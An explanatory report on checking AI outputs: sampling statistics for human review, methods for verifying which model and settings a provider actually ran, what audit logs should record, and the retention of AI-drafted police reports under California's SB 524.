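False alarms also cost money. If a reviewer with *EduPanel*'s success rates read 1,000 drafts containing 20 errors, the reviewer would catch about 9 errors and object to 98 correct drafts. If settling each false alarm takes $20 of work, this adds about $2 per draft, which hardly matters. If each false alarm delays a sale and costs $500, the added cost is $49 per draft, which cancels the benefit of the check.

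### How many outputs to sample

The rule needs a value for p, and a company can estimate it by checking a random sample. A reviewer finds an error in any one output with probability p × s, so the chance of finding at least one in n outputs is

1 − (1 − ps)^n

If 2% of outputs contain an error, a reviewer who catches every error needs to check 149 outputs for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors needs to check 249. These figures assume that the sample is random, that errors occur independently and that the reviewer is equally good throughout.

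Outputs can still contain errors when a review of a sample finds none. If a perfect reviewer checks 300 outputs and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain no errors. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of outputs checked. If the reviewer misses some errors, the limit is that figure divided by the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the share of errors they catch.

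| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Checks for a 95% chance of finding an error, if 2% of outputs have one | Upper limit on the error rate after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 149 | 1.0% |
| 60% | 249 | 1.7% |
| 44% | 339 | 2.3% |

A company that assumes its reviewers are perfect will therefore report too low a limit. It can estimate their sensitivity by planting known errors in the outputs they review, but a small test gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. The planted errors also need to resemble real ones, or the estimate will not apply to real errors.

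A clean sample may not be enough to justify stopping checks. After 300 clean checks, p × s could still be about 1%, so with losses of $5,000 a check could be worth up to $50. To justify dropping a check that costs $10, the company would need to show that p × s is below 0.2%, which takes about 1,500 clean checks. Those results apply only to the system that produced the sample. *From Process to Evidence* notes that a model's performance is often unstable even within a named version, so the company may have to restart the count after an update.

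Sampling can also hide a problem in a small part of the work. If a company's drafts are almost all simple sales contracts and a few are complicated leases, 300 randomly chosen drafts might include only three leases. The company would need a separate sample of leases to learn anything useful about them.

### What a sample leaves in place

Reviewing a sample helps estimate how often errors occur, but it corrects only the errors the reviewer catches in that sample. Suppose the company produces 10,000 contracts a month and 2% contain a serious error, or 200 in all. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and checks 249 contracts will find about three. The other 197 or so go out to customers. Finding three gives the company good reason to suspect a problem, and it can then change the system or go back over earlier contracts.

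Sampling can prevent some errors by making people more careful. Suppose an employee passes on AI drafts without reading them, and 50 of those drafts contain errors. If the company reviews one draft in 20 and its reviewers catch 60% of errors, the chance of catching any given error is only 3%, but the chance of catching at least one of the 50 is about 78%. An employee who knows this has a reason to read the drafts. Deterrence helps only where a person can prevent the error, because the threat of a check does not make the model more careful.

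People should therefore check every output whose consequences could be grave or irreversible, such as a drug dose or the demolition of a building, before anyone acts on it. The arithmetic also supports this, because with the same error rate and sensitivity, a check is worth up to $60,000 when a failure would cost $5 million.

Reviewers miss some errors even when they check every output. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find 120 of the 200 in a month's contracts and miss 80. A second reviewer who also catches 60%, and whose misses are independent of the first's, would reduce the number missed to 32. Where an error could do the most harm, an organisation therefore also needs safeguards that work when reviewers fail, such as a limit on the dose a machine can deliver.

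Fully reviewing high-stakes outputs leaves less time for everything else. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which code changes can skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

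## Proving which model and settings produced an output

A company's record of checked outputs applies only to the model that produced them, but the provider could switch to a cheaper model under the same name without the company finding out. The text the company gets back doesn't show which model ran, at what numerical precision, or with what hidden instructions.

Providers can save money by changing the model or its settings. Song (2026) lists the main ways in *FlashProve-Next*. A provider can switch to a smaller model when demand is high, drop the early part of a long conversation, or allow a reasoning model fewer tokens for reasoning. It can also quantise the model by storing its weights with fewer bits.

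Faults can also be accidental, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites two incidents. Moonshot AI, the developer of the open model Kimi K2, compared other companies' versions of it with a reference version. Some vendors' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference on rough statistics about how the model called tools. In the other incident, a bug that went undetected for weeks stopped Anthropic's servers from choosing the most likely tokens. The affected models put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and made obvious syntax errors in code.

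*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) defines inference verification as confirming that a specific model, running correctly, produced a given text. If the provider and the person checking had identical hardware and batch-invariant kernels, the checker could rerun the request and look for an exact match. Karvonen and colleagues expect services to keep mixing GPU types and software, so a practical test has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from those caused by a different model.

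### Replaying a finished answer

Their main method, Token-DiFR (short for "token divergence from reference"), requires a verifier with a trusted copy of the model. The verifier could be a customer, an auditor or the provider itself. The method makes use of the way many servers, including vLLM, pick tokens. Instead of calculating probabilities and drawing from them, the server adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total:

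total(i) = z(i) + T × g(i)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and g(i) is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this noise, each token is chosen with exactly the probability given by the usual formula. The server calculates the noise from the seed, so anyone who has the seed can recreate it.

The check has five steps:

1. The customer sends a request with an agreed seed, and the provider generates the answer as usual.
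2. The verifier feeds the request and the finished answer into the trusted copy together, and gets the scores for every position in one pass.
3. At each position, the verifier recreates the noise from the seed, adds it to the scores and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The verifier subtracts the total of the token in the provider's answer from that highest total. The gap is 0 if the two tokens are the same.
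5. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens, with a cap on extreme values, and compares the average with those from runs known to be honest.

The main problem with an ordinary rerun is that one different token changes everything after it. The second step avoids this because the trusted copy always works from the provider's own text, so a mismatch at the tenth token does not affect the comparison at the eleventh. Processing a finished text is also faster than generating one, because the model can handle all the positions at once. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times.

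### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model is about to state the notice period in a lease, with a temperature of 1 and only three tokens to choose from. The scores come from the trusted copy, and the noise is generated from the seed.

| Token | Score | Chance of being picked, over all seeds | Noise from this seed | Total | Gap if the provider's answer has this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
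| sixty | 5.00 | 68% | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| thirty | 4.20 | 31% | 1.05 | 5.25 | 0.05 |
| ninety | 1.00 | 1% | 0.60 | 1.60 | 3.70 |

The verifier expects "sixty". If the provider's answer has "thirty" instead, the two words' totals differ by only 0.05. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring numbers around 5 are about 0.03 apart, so a small rounding difference could have put "thirty" ahead. If the answer has "ninety", the gap is 3.70. Rounding rarely changes a total that much, so the verifier should suspect a different model, a wrong setting or an edit to the text.

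Without the seed, the verifier would know only that the model picks "thirty" about 31% of the time and "ninety" about 1% of the time, so neither answer would be strong evidence of anything. The seed removes nearly all of this variation because it fixes which token the model should pick in this run.

Even so, one gap of 3.70 is not proof. When Karvonen and colleagues generated text with Qwen3-30B-A3B on A100 GPUs and checked it on newer H200s, about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 4. If such gaps occur independently, a 500-token answer has about a 40% chance of containing at least one. When they generated and checked the text on H200s with the same set-up, only about one token in 100,000 had a gap above 2.4. The effect also depends on the model, since changing the GPU made little difference for Llama 3.1 8B.

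### How much text the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match exactly between provider and verifier. A badly configured server also produces many matching tokens, so this figure needs a comparison. The table gives the share of tokens that matched a verifier using an H200.

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, on an H200 | 99% | nearly 100% |
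| Correct, on an A100 | 99% | 97% |
| Weights quantised to 4 bits | 92% | 93% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, at least three-quarters of the tokens matched, because one token is often so much more likely than the others that the noise rarely changes which one is chosen. A short answer from a quantised model may therefore be identical to one from the full model, so the verifier has to combine evidence from many tokens.

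The researchers measured how well the average gap separates faulty servers from honest ones using the AUC, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms. The AUC equals the probability that a random batch of text from a faulty server scores higher than a random batch from an honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For 4-bit quantisation of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was above 0.999 with batches of 300 tokens, so the honest batch scored higher in fewer than one pair in 1,000.

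A high AUC can still leave too many false accusations for practical use, so Karvonen and colleagues also calculated a stricter version that considers only thresholds with false-alarm rates below 1%. This stricter AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

Smaller faults take more text to detect. A common way to save memory is to store the KV cache, the data the model keeps about earlier tokens, in 8 bits. Detecting this typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Detecting a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1 was harder still. When the honest comparison runs for Qwen3-30B-A3B came from a mixture of GPUs, the average gap could not reliably reveal the change even with 10,000 tokens, because the threshold had to allow for all the variation between honest machines. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough.

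The choice of statistic also affects which bugs a provider can detect. In one test, a simulated bug made the server choose at random between the two leading tokens 1% of the time. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on mixed hardware, the average gap did not reveal this bug, but a statistic that counted only the rarest, largest gaps did with 10,000 tokens. A provider looking for unknown bugs should therefore track several statistics.

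The test pools tokens from many answers, so its result applies to the service as a whole. It could easily miss a provider using a cheaper model for one answer in 100, and a 50-token answer is too short to test well by itself.

### When the verifier has no seed

If the provider will not share a seed, the verifier can calculate how improbable each token is under the trusted copy of the model and average the results. This needs about five to ten times as much text as a test with the seed to detect some faults, such as quantisation, and a dishonest provider can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues quantised Llama 3.1 8B to 4 bits, then adjusted the temperature until the average matched that of the unquantised model. The seedless test then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

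At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the verifier needs no seed. In November 2025, the researchers used this to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public, sending each the same 2,000 prompts. Groq's results were close to those of the full 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of an 8-bit version, as each company advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference, so a large difference does not show that a company is cheating or that its answers are worse. A dishonest company could also run the full model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at other temperatures.

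Every version of this test requires the model's weights and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt, so Anthropic could use it to look for bugs in its own service, but its customers could not.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

A provider can make checking much quicker by saving some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before the token scores. TOPLOC, an earlier method, saves the 128 largest final-layer activations for every 32 tokens, packed into 258 bytes. The verifier runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and compares the resulting activations with the saved ones.

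Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, starts with the whole list of activations at one position, which has at least 4,096 numbers in a modern model. The provider multiplies the list by a random matrix to compress it to, say, eight numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two short lists. This works because random compression roughly preserves the distance between the original lists. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and it sent 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

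Activations provide more information than tokens because they differ even when two models choose the same word. But matching activations show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. If someone at the provider types "The tenant must give ninety days' notice" and runs that sentence through the advertised model, the activations will match the verifier's even though the model did not write the sentence. Activation-DiFR showed the same weakness in the experiments. On the strict version of AUC, it did no better than guessing at detecting a wrong seed, which changes how the server picks tokens but not how the model processes them.

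This matters less if the provider's only motive is to save money, since creating the activations requires running the full model on the text. A customer worried about altered answers also needs to check how the server chose the tokens, using a method such as Token-DiFR.

### Tests a customer can run alone

A customer can check a hosted model without the provider's help by comparing it with a trusted copy. In model equality testing, the customer sends the same prompts to both and tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The test compares text, so it needs no seeds or token scores. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the security of hosted models, reports that the test typically detected a distortion about 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt.

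Gao and colleagues applied their test in mid-2024 to nine companies offering four Llama models. Of the 31 services they tested, 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had released. A customer using a closed model has no weights to compare with, so the test can show only that the service has changed since the customer last sampled it. According to Song, the test also fails when the provider substitutes another model for 20% or less of requests.

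*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) describes a cheaper test. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, a model keeps giving the same few answers, and these differ between models. Bruckner asked 165 models ten such questions in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, including requests for a random letter, colour, city and coin flip. Most models answered each question 30 times in each language. For a typical question, the most common answer made up 71% of the replies.

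To check a service, the customer collects the same kind of answers from it and from a trusted source of the model, such as the original developer. The difference between the two sets gives a score from 0 (identical) to 1 (no answers in common). At the threshold where the test wrongly rejected genuine models as often as it wrongly accepted different ones, both error rates were 7.3%. With about 120 one-word queries, both rates were 10.6%. Collecting the full set of answers cost about $0.21 per model.

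An error rate of 7.3% is good enough for choosing which services to investigate, but not for accusing one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services secretly run a different model. The test would catch about 93 of them and wrongly flag about 66 of the other 900, so around four in ten flags would be wrong. The published error rates also come from telling different models apart, which is easier than spotting a lightly quantised copy of the right one. The test also excludes models that always reason before answering, because it relies on a model's immediate reply.

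Still, Bruckner found that in 10 of 34 cases where two companies offered the same model, the two versions' answers differed as much as those of different models would. Bruckner also could not distinguish one company's flagship model, sold under its own brand, from an open Qwen model.

Both tests check the service only on the day they are run, so they cannot establish which model wrote a particular contract last March. In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) try to solve this harder problem for image generators. When a provider submits a generator for certification, an auditor collects images from it and trains a detector on the fine pixel patterns it leaves. The detector can later be used to check whether a single image fits the certified generator, with a threshold that rejects about 1% of images that did come from it. This works only if the provider is honest when supplying the first set of images.

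Yao and Juarez also explain that a watermark is not enough, because a provider that controls the watermark can add it to images from any generator. The same objection applies to a signed receipt that names the model, since the party the customer wants to check is the one that signs it.

### Trusted hardware

Customers can rely on a chip manufacturer's word instead of the provider's. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software in that area. A customer who knows what the approved software looks like can check the attestation against it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, combines attestation with published copies of its software.

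The slowdown from this protection is usually small. Zhou and colleagues report less than 7% for most requests on NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. Song cites measurements on the H100, a Hopper GPU, that show a slowdown of 2.9% with 64 requests at a time but 15.4% with one. The 64-request figure is more relevant to a large provider, whose servers are busy.

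The customer still has to trust the manufacturer's keys and internal software. Researchers have extracted secrets from sealed areas by observing side effects such as timing. Song adds that the GPU scheme does not cover other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. But for a provider that already uses suitable GPUs, attestation is much closer to everyday use than the mathematical alternative.

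### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing the secret data it used. A provider could use one to show that an answer came from a particular set of weights while keeping the weights private. The customer would not need to have a copy of the model or trust the hardware.

These proofs are slow to produce. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system took about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama 2 7B. Another, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days if each token needed its own proof. Newer systems are far more efficient. FlashProve, from 2026, can prove a 400-billion-parameter model's computation in roughly 72 times the time a GPU needs to process the same text.

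These systems also tend to prove a different version of the model from the one customers use. Proofs work most easily with whole numbers, so the provider proves a whole-number version, while customers use the ordinary floating-point version. The two sometimes choose different tokens. In one system that Song describes, they agreed on only about 85% of tokens at temperature 0. When they disagree, an honest provider cannot prove the answer it gave.

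### Spot checks on the computation

Song's FlashProve-Next, released in November 2026, is meant to prove answers from the model as it really runs. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, hidden prompts and rules for choosing tokens. This short code fixes the data without revealing it, so the provider cannot later change the weights without changing the code. The provider's software then records the numbers passing between blocks of the computation during normal customer use.

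After each answer, the provider commits to this record too. A hash function, which turns any data into an unpredictable number, uses that commitment and the visible answer to pick a random set of blocks. The provider must prove that each block is correct to within a small allowance for rounding. The provider learns which blocks it must prove only after it has committed to all of them. Blocks that involve more computation are more likely to be picked, so a provider cannot hide a large reduction in computation by limiting it to a few of those blocks.

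If a share s of the computation is wrong, k checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)^k. With half of it wrong, 20 checks would miss about once in a million tries. Song requires 105, because a dishonest provider could privately alter its record and try again until the hash picks only good blocks. Allowing for 2^64 attempts, the chance that one ever succeeds is at most

2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41

which is less than one in a trillion. The system makes 105 checks on how the model processed the input, 105 on how it computed the answer and 105 on how the server chose the tokens, for a total of 315.

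So far, complete proofs with this many checks exist only for a very small model. Song tested Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, on an exchange of 152 tokens, 10 of which were the visible answer. The model took 3.8 seconds to respond and the proof took 3,878 seconds, about 1,000 times as long. An ordinary processor could verify the proof in 12 seconds. A later version took 570 seconds, about 103 times as long as the response, but it also ran on a larger GPU and used only 153 checks. That many checks is enough if an outside party supplies the randomness after the provider has committed, because private retries are then useless. The system has also produced a proof for the larger Qwen3-4B, but with only six checks, far too few for a useful guarantee.

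On the small model, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest or malformed ones, including attempts to use 4-bit weights, skip layers and change the hidden system prompt. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers. Because proving an answer takes 103 times as much computing as generating it, that would still roughly double the provider's computing.

### What the default threshold allows

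By default, FlashProve-Next guarantees only that less than half of the computation was wrong and that fewer than half of the tokens broke the rule for choosing them. A provider could skip just under half of the work on every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass.

Song defends this default by pointing to how providers are likely to cheat. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. Quantising the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits put 68% of the computation outside the allowance for rounding. A provider that mixed good and bad work to stay just below the threshold would have to keep two models loaded, which reduces the saving.

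A stricter threshold is possible, at a price.

| Share of wrong work that the guarantee rules out | Checks per answer | Approximate cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1× |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6× |

None of these settings protects against a change to a single important word. Changing "sixty" to "ninety" in a page about a lease alters one token out of several hundred, well within even the 10% limit. Song acknowledges that the system does not aim to catch such small edits. It is a defence against a provider that cuts costs, so a customer worried about a deliberate change to one figure would need another method.

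### Who can use these methods

Most of these methods need the provider's cooperation. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 defences for hosted models, including ten cryptographic or hardware defences against a dishonest or prying provider. Eight of the ten mainly keep the customer's data private, and the other two are zkLLM and the GPUs with sealed areas. Customers cannot adopt any of the ten alone, because the provider has to run the protocol or switch on the hardware. Model equality testing is the only defence in the survey that lets customers check a model by themselves.

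Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and laws, including the EU's AI Act and guidance from NIST, and found no requirement that customers be able to verify which model handled a request. Customers also cannot check whether they are billed correctly for hidden reasoning, which often uses more than ten times as many tokens as the visible answer.

A customer's best option depends on whether the model is open or closed. With an open model, the customer can choose a provider that accepts seeds and discloses its full prompt template, then replay a sample of answers on a trusted machine. The customer could also run the model itself, so that it doesn't need proof from a provider. With a closed model, a large buyer might be able to negotiate for attestation, but a small one can do little more than watch for changes in the service's behaviour.

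### A genuine answer can still be false

Proof of origin, like a matching rerun, does not show that an answer is correct. If the advertised model misreads a sixty-day notice period as thirty days, its answer can still pass the replay, the activation check, the attestation and the zero-knowledge proof.

The same is true of false information the model receives. If an agent searches the web and finds a page with the wrong price, FlashProve-Next can show that the model processed that page correctly. Song explicitly states that the guarantee does not cover whether the information returned by outside tools is true.

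## What a log must record when the run cannot be repeated

A verifier needs the seed and the complete input to replay an answer, and a reviewer needs the customer's message to check a refund, so someone must have kept them. For ordinary software, a brief log (an automatic record of events as they happen) is often enough, because an investigator can rerun the program. When a generative AI run cannot be repeated, the log has to record, during the run, anything an investigator might need later. The aim is an audit trail, which is a set of logs complete enough to reconstruct who and what produced an output and which checks it passed.

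### From causes to fields

Sampling and batching can change the text from one run to the next, so the deployer (the party that uses an AI system in its own work) has to save the output exactly as the model returned it. The seed and temperature are also worth recording, because a verifier with a trusted copy of the model needs them to replay the answer, but they cannot replace the saved output because they do not control the batching.

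Providers retire models, and sometimes change them without changing the name. The log should include the most specific version name the provider returns, and the date and time of the run. The name is an unverified claim by the provider, but the time is useful even if the name is wrong. After OpenAI's backend change of November 2024, researchers could separate earlier results from later ones only because they knew when each run took place.

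A deployer that writes its own system prompt should save the text the model received rather than the template, because software may fill in parts of the template for each run, such as the date in Llama 3.2's. If the provider adds hidden instructions, only the provider can log them.

Inputs disappear too, so the log should include a copy of the request and any attached file, unless the original is sure to outlast the output. Many systems also search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. The log should hold those passages or point to a version that nobody can overwrite. If an assistant answers a question about parental leave in March and the company rewrites its leave policy in May, an ordinary link to the policy will lead to text that was never in the prompt.

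The log must also save the results each tool returned. If an agent recommends the cheapest supplier on Monday and prices change by Thursday, a reviewer needs the saved prices to check whether the recommendation was right. The log also needs the exact request the agent sent to each tool, because an entry such as "searched for suppliers" would not show that the agent searched the wrong country.

### A transcript is not an audit trail

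A complete copy of the input and output may not show whether the system should have answered. In a 2026 article, ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and manage information systems, gives the example of an internal assistant that correctly answers a question about executives' pay, using data that the person asking had no right to see. Checking the answer for mistakes would not reveal the problem. ISACA argues that a record of only the prompt and the answer is not an audit trail.

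The article lists four things a log should show: who or what made the request; which data the system retrieved, used, filtered or denied, and whether it had authority to use them; which policies and safeguards were in force; and which model, configuration and data version were active. Without a record of denied access, a reviewer could not see that a user had failed five times to open a salary file before getting the figures through an AI assistant.

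The log should also record the input each check received. In the earlier example of the green lamp, the second model approved the refund without seeing the customer's message. An entry reading "second model: pass" would not reveal this, but an entry that included the model's input would show that the message was missing.

If an employee edits a model's draft before sending it, the log should keep both versions, or nobody can tell later whether a mistake came from the model or the employee. The log should also record who approved the output, when, and exactly which version they approved. It would help to record what the approver looked at, since people can click "approve" without reading the text.

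Researchers and officials from several countries have set out a similar list in a report on managing the risks of agents, a companion to the *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The report's third principle, auditability, is that authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions both during a run and afterwards. The report asks developers to build systems that capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes, and reasoning traces, including plans that the agent considered and rejected. Deployers should then configure and protect the logs. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them must keep their separate logs consistent.

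A reasoning trace is text the model wrote, and it may not match the computation that led to the action. It can help an investigator decide where to look, but the tool calls and their results are better evidence of what happened.

Bengio and colleagues also recommend giving users a way to inspect what an agent did for them. They cite OpenAI's proposal for an "action ledger", a list of actions that the user can review without approving each step in advance. A customer who sees "refund requested: item damaged" in the ledger might notice the error sooner than the shop would.

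### What the standard fields cover

Software teams already have shared names for much of this. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines how programs report what they are doing, so that one company's tools can read another's records. The basic record is a span, which describes one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies the fields for such a call and which of them software should fill in by default. Its *Gen AI* has a longer list of fields, including some for evaluating outputs.

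| What to record | Question it answers | OpenTelemetry field | Recorded by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | What did the model receive? | `gen_ai.input.messages` | No |
| Retrieved documents | What information could the answer draw on? | `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No |
| System prompt | Which standing instructions applied? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | No |
| Model version | Which model answered, according to the provider? | `gen_ai.response.model` | Yes, if available |
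| Settings and seed | Can a verifier replay the choice of tokens? | `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.seed` and others | Yes, if the request includes them |
| Raw output | What did the model write before anyone changed it? | `gen_ai.output.messages` | No |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do, and what came back? | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No, only the tool's name |
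| Policy checks | Did the rules allow this, and which rule decided? | None for access rules; `gen_ai.evaluation` fields can hold a score for the output | – |
| Human edits | Which words are a person's? | None | – |
| Approval | Who accepted the result, and which version of it? | None | – |

A company that keeps the default settings will have a record of the model, the temperature and the number of tokens, but not of the question or the answer. ISACA considers even a transcript, which would include both, inadequate.

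OpenTelemetry chose this default because prompts and answers are often long and often contain personal information, and storing them with ordinary performance data would expose them to every engineer who looks at that data. Length is the weaker reason for text. An English token averages about four characters, so a run of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, and a million such runs take up about 40 gigabytes. Privacy is harder to deal with. For systems in real use, OpenTelemetry suggests keeping the content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference in the span. Its documentation lists a common way of writing those references as still to do.

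Even when content recording is on, some settings that suit engineers would leave an audit trail incomplete. The OpenTelemetry conventions allow software to shorten long messages, which could cut off the one clause of a lease that mattered. For retrieved documents, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score, so a log could follow the conventions and still omit the text the model read. Operators also commonly keep only a sample of spans to save money. A sample is enough to measure average response times, but an auditor usually needs a particular run, which the sample may not include. OpenTelemetry partly addresses this by recommending that any procedure for saving content separately run whether or not the span is in the sample.

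The rows at the bottom of the table are empty because the conventions describe calls made by software, while a person may edit the answer hours later in a word processor. To link those edits to the original call, a deployer could copy the model's response identifier, which OpenTelemetry does have a field for, into its own record of edits and approvals.

The names may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that in late August they still had "Development" status there and no official release. A deployer that adopts them now should record which version it used, or its old logs may become hard to read.

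### Police reports written by Draft One

Police reports show what happens when some of these fields are missing. They influence whether prosecutors bring charges and how judges sentence, and one sentence in a report may decide a trial. Draft One, a program made by Axon, writes first drafts of these reports. Axon is the largest supplier of body-worn cameras to US police departments, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group.

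Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in May of that year, describes the process:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera's audio uploads automatically, and software transcribes it.
2. Five minutes or more after the recording ends, the officer opens Draft One and selects one or more recordings.
3. The officer states the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether anyone was arrested, and chooses a length, from about 200 to 800 words.
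4. Draft One suggests details to add. The officer can type or dictate notes, which the program works into the text.
5. The officer previews the draft, inserts it into an editor, revises it, fills in any bracketed gaps and signs a statement before copying or submitting it.

The program works from the transcript and does not analyse the video. By default it writes in the first person, so AI-written sentences use "I saw" or "I asked", as if the officer had written them.

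In July 2025, EFF published an investigation of Axon's Draft One, based on Axon's manuals and, according to an EFF press release, public records from dozens of police agencies. At the time, Draft One did not save its first draft or any later version. The officer pasted the text into the police report, and the draft was gone once the officer closed the window. No record showed which words came from the AI and which from the officer. If an officer generated several drafts from the same recording, there was also no record of whether the AI had interpreted the audio differently each time.

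Running Draft One again on the recording, which usually survived, could not have shown what the officer read on the screen. It would have produced a new draft, perhaps from a newer model, and without the notes the officer had supplied the first time.

Draft One's audit logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Finding the reports written with Draft One could also be hard. The police department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it could not list them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the product's name. Axon has since made this easier. The May 2026 manual describes a usage report that covers all of an agency's officers.

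### Why Axon did not keep the drafts

Axon deliberately chose not to keep the drafts. In a recorded discussion that EFF quotes, an Axon product manager said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and the attorneys' offices they work with, and that customers would not have to worry about extra copies. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. The Axon manual still gives a related reason why one of the company's products does not save an officer's work in progress to the cloud, which is to prevent reports from being stored outside the agency's own records system.

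EFF answers that a word-processor draft records one person's thinking, while Axon's Draft One involves two parties. EFF would treat the version the software gives the officer and the version the officer edits as separate records.

EFF's argument is stronger. An officer at least thought of the sentences he typed and then deleted, but an AI draft can contain a statement that nobody made or witnessed. If that statement ends up in the final report, a defence lawyer has good reason to ask where it came from. The word-processor comparison would be stronger if the only issue were whether the officer stands behind the final text.

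Axon's concern about copies has more merit, because someone has to find, disclose and eventually delete every extra version, and a large department produces thousands of reports. That is a reason to limit the number of drafts kept, but it does not justify keeping none. Having to disclose a draft is also partly a sign that it could matter to a case.

The lack of a draft also affects testimony. EFF points out that if an officer's account in court differs from the report, the officer can blame the AI and admit only to careless editing, which is much less serious than lying. The missing draft could also hurt an honest officer, who would have no way to prove that a false sentence came from the software.

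Some prosecutors decided not to rely on such reports at all. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police it would not accept narratives written with AI assistance.

### What California's law requires

California responded with a law, SB 524, which the governor signed on 10 October 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. Its author, State Senator Jesse Arreguín, said in the California Senate's *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* that AI systems often invent things and that a police report can affect whether the state takes away someone's freedom. The enacted text, available in AGORA's *California SB 524*, covers any official report that police generate fully or partly with AI. It has four main requirements:

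1. The report must name every AI program used and state prominently, on each page or within the body of the text, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence."
2. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed it and that its facts are true.
3. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report.
4. For the same period, the agency must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video and audio footage used.

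The law defines the first draft as the initial document "produced solely by artificial intelligence". Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a lawyer cannot attribute an AI-written sentence to the officer unless it appears in the signed report.

LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), a law firm's briefing for public agencies, says that agencies must keep all drafts and that the audit trail must identify who made edits. The enacted law requires neither. PORAC, a police organisation quoted in KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), said the original bill would have made agencies keep every AI-generated, interim and final version of a report. It had lobbied against this as a burden on short-staffed departments, and welcomed the narrower law.

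The compromise keeps the most useful versions, the first draft and the official report, so anyone can compare them to see what changed. The comparison doesn't show the order of the changes, or any sentence that the officer added and later removed. A more serious problem is that the law does not require agencies to record the model version, its instructions or settings, or anything the officer typed into the program before it wrote the draft.

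When the governor signed the bill, EFF saw three ways for departments using Draft One to comply: Axon could change the product, officers could save the drafts themselves, or departments could stop using the product. Fresno's police department told KVPR that it was working with its vendor to store the first draft and that the software already produced the rest of the audit trail.

### What Axon keeps now

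The Axon manual describes a feature, due for release in December 2025, that lets US agencies keep the original drafts and download them as text files. The feature is off by default, and an administrator has to switch it on. Axon says this is so that agencies do not start storing drafts before they have updated their policies. That is reasonable as a first step, but an agency that never changes the setting will keep losing its drafts.

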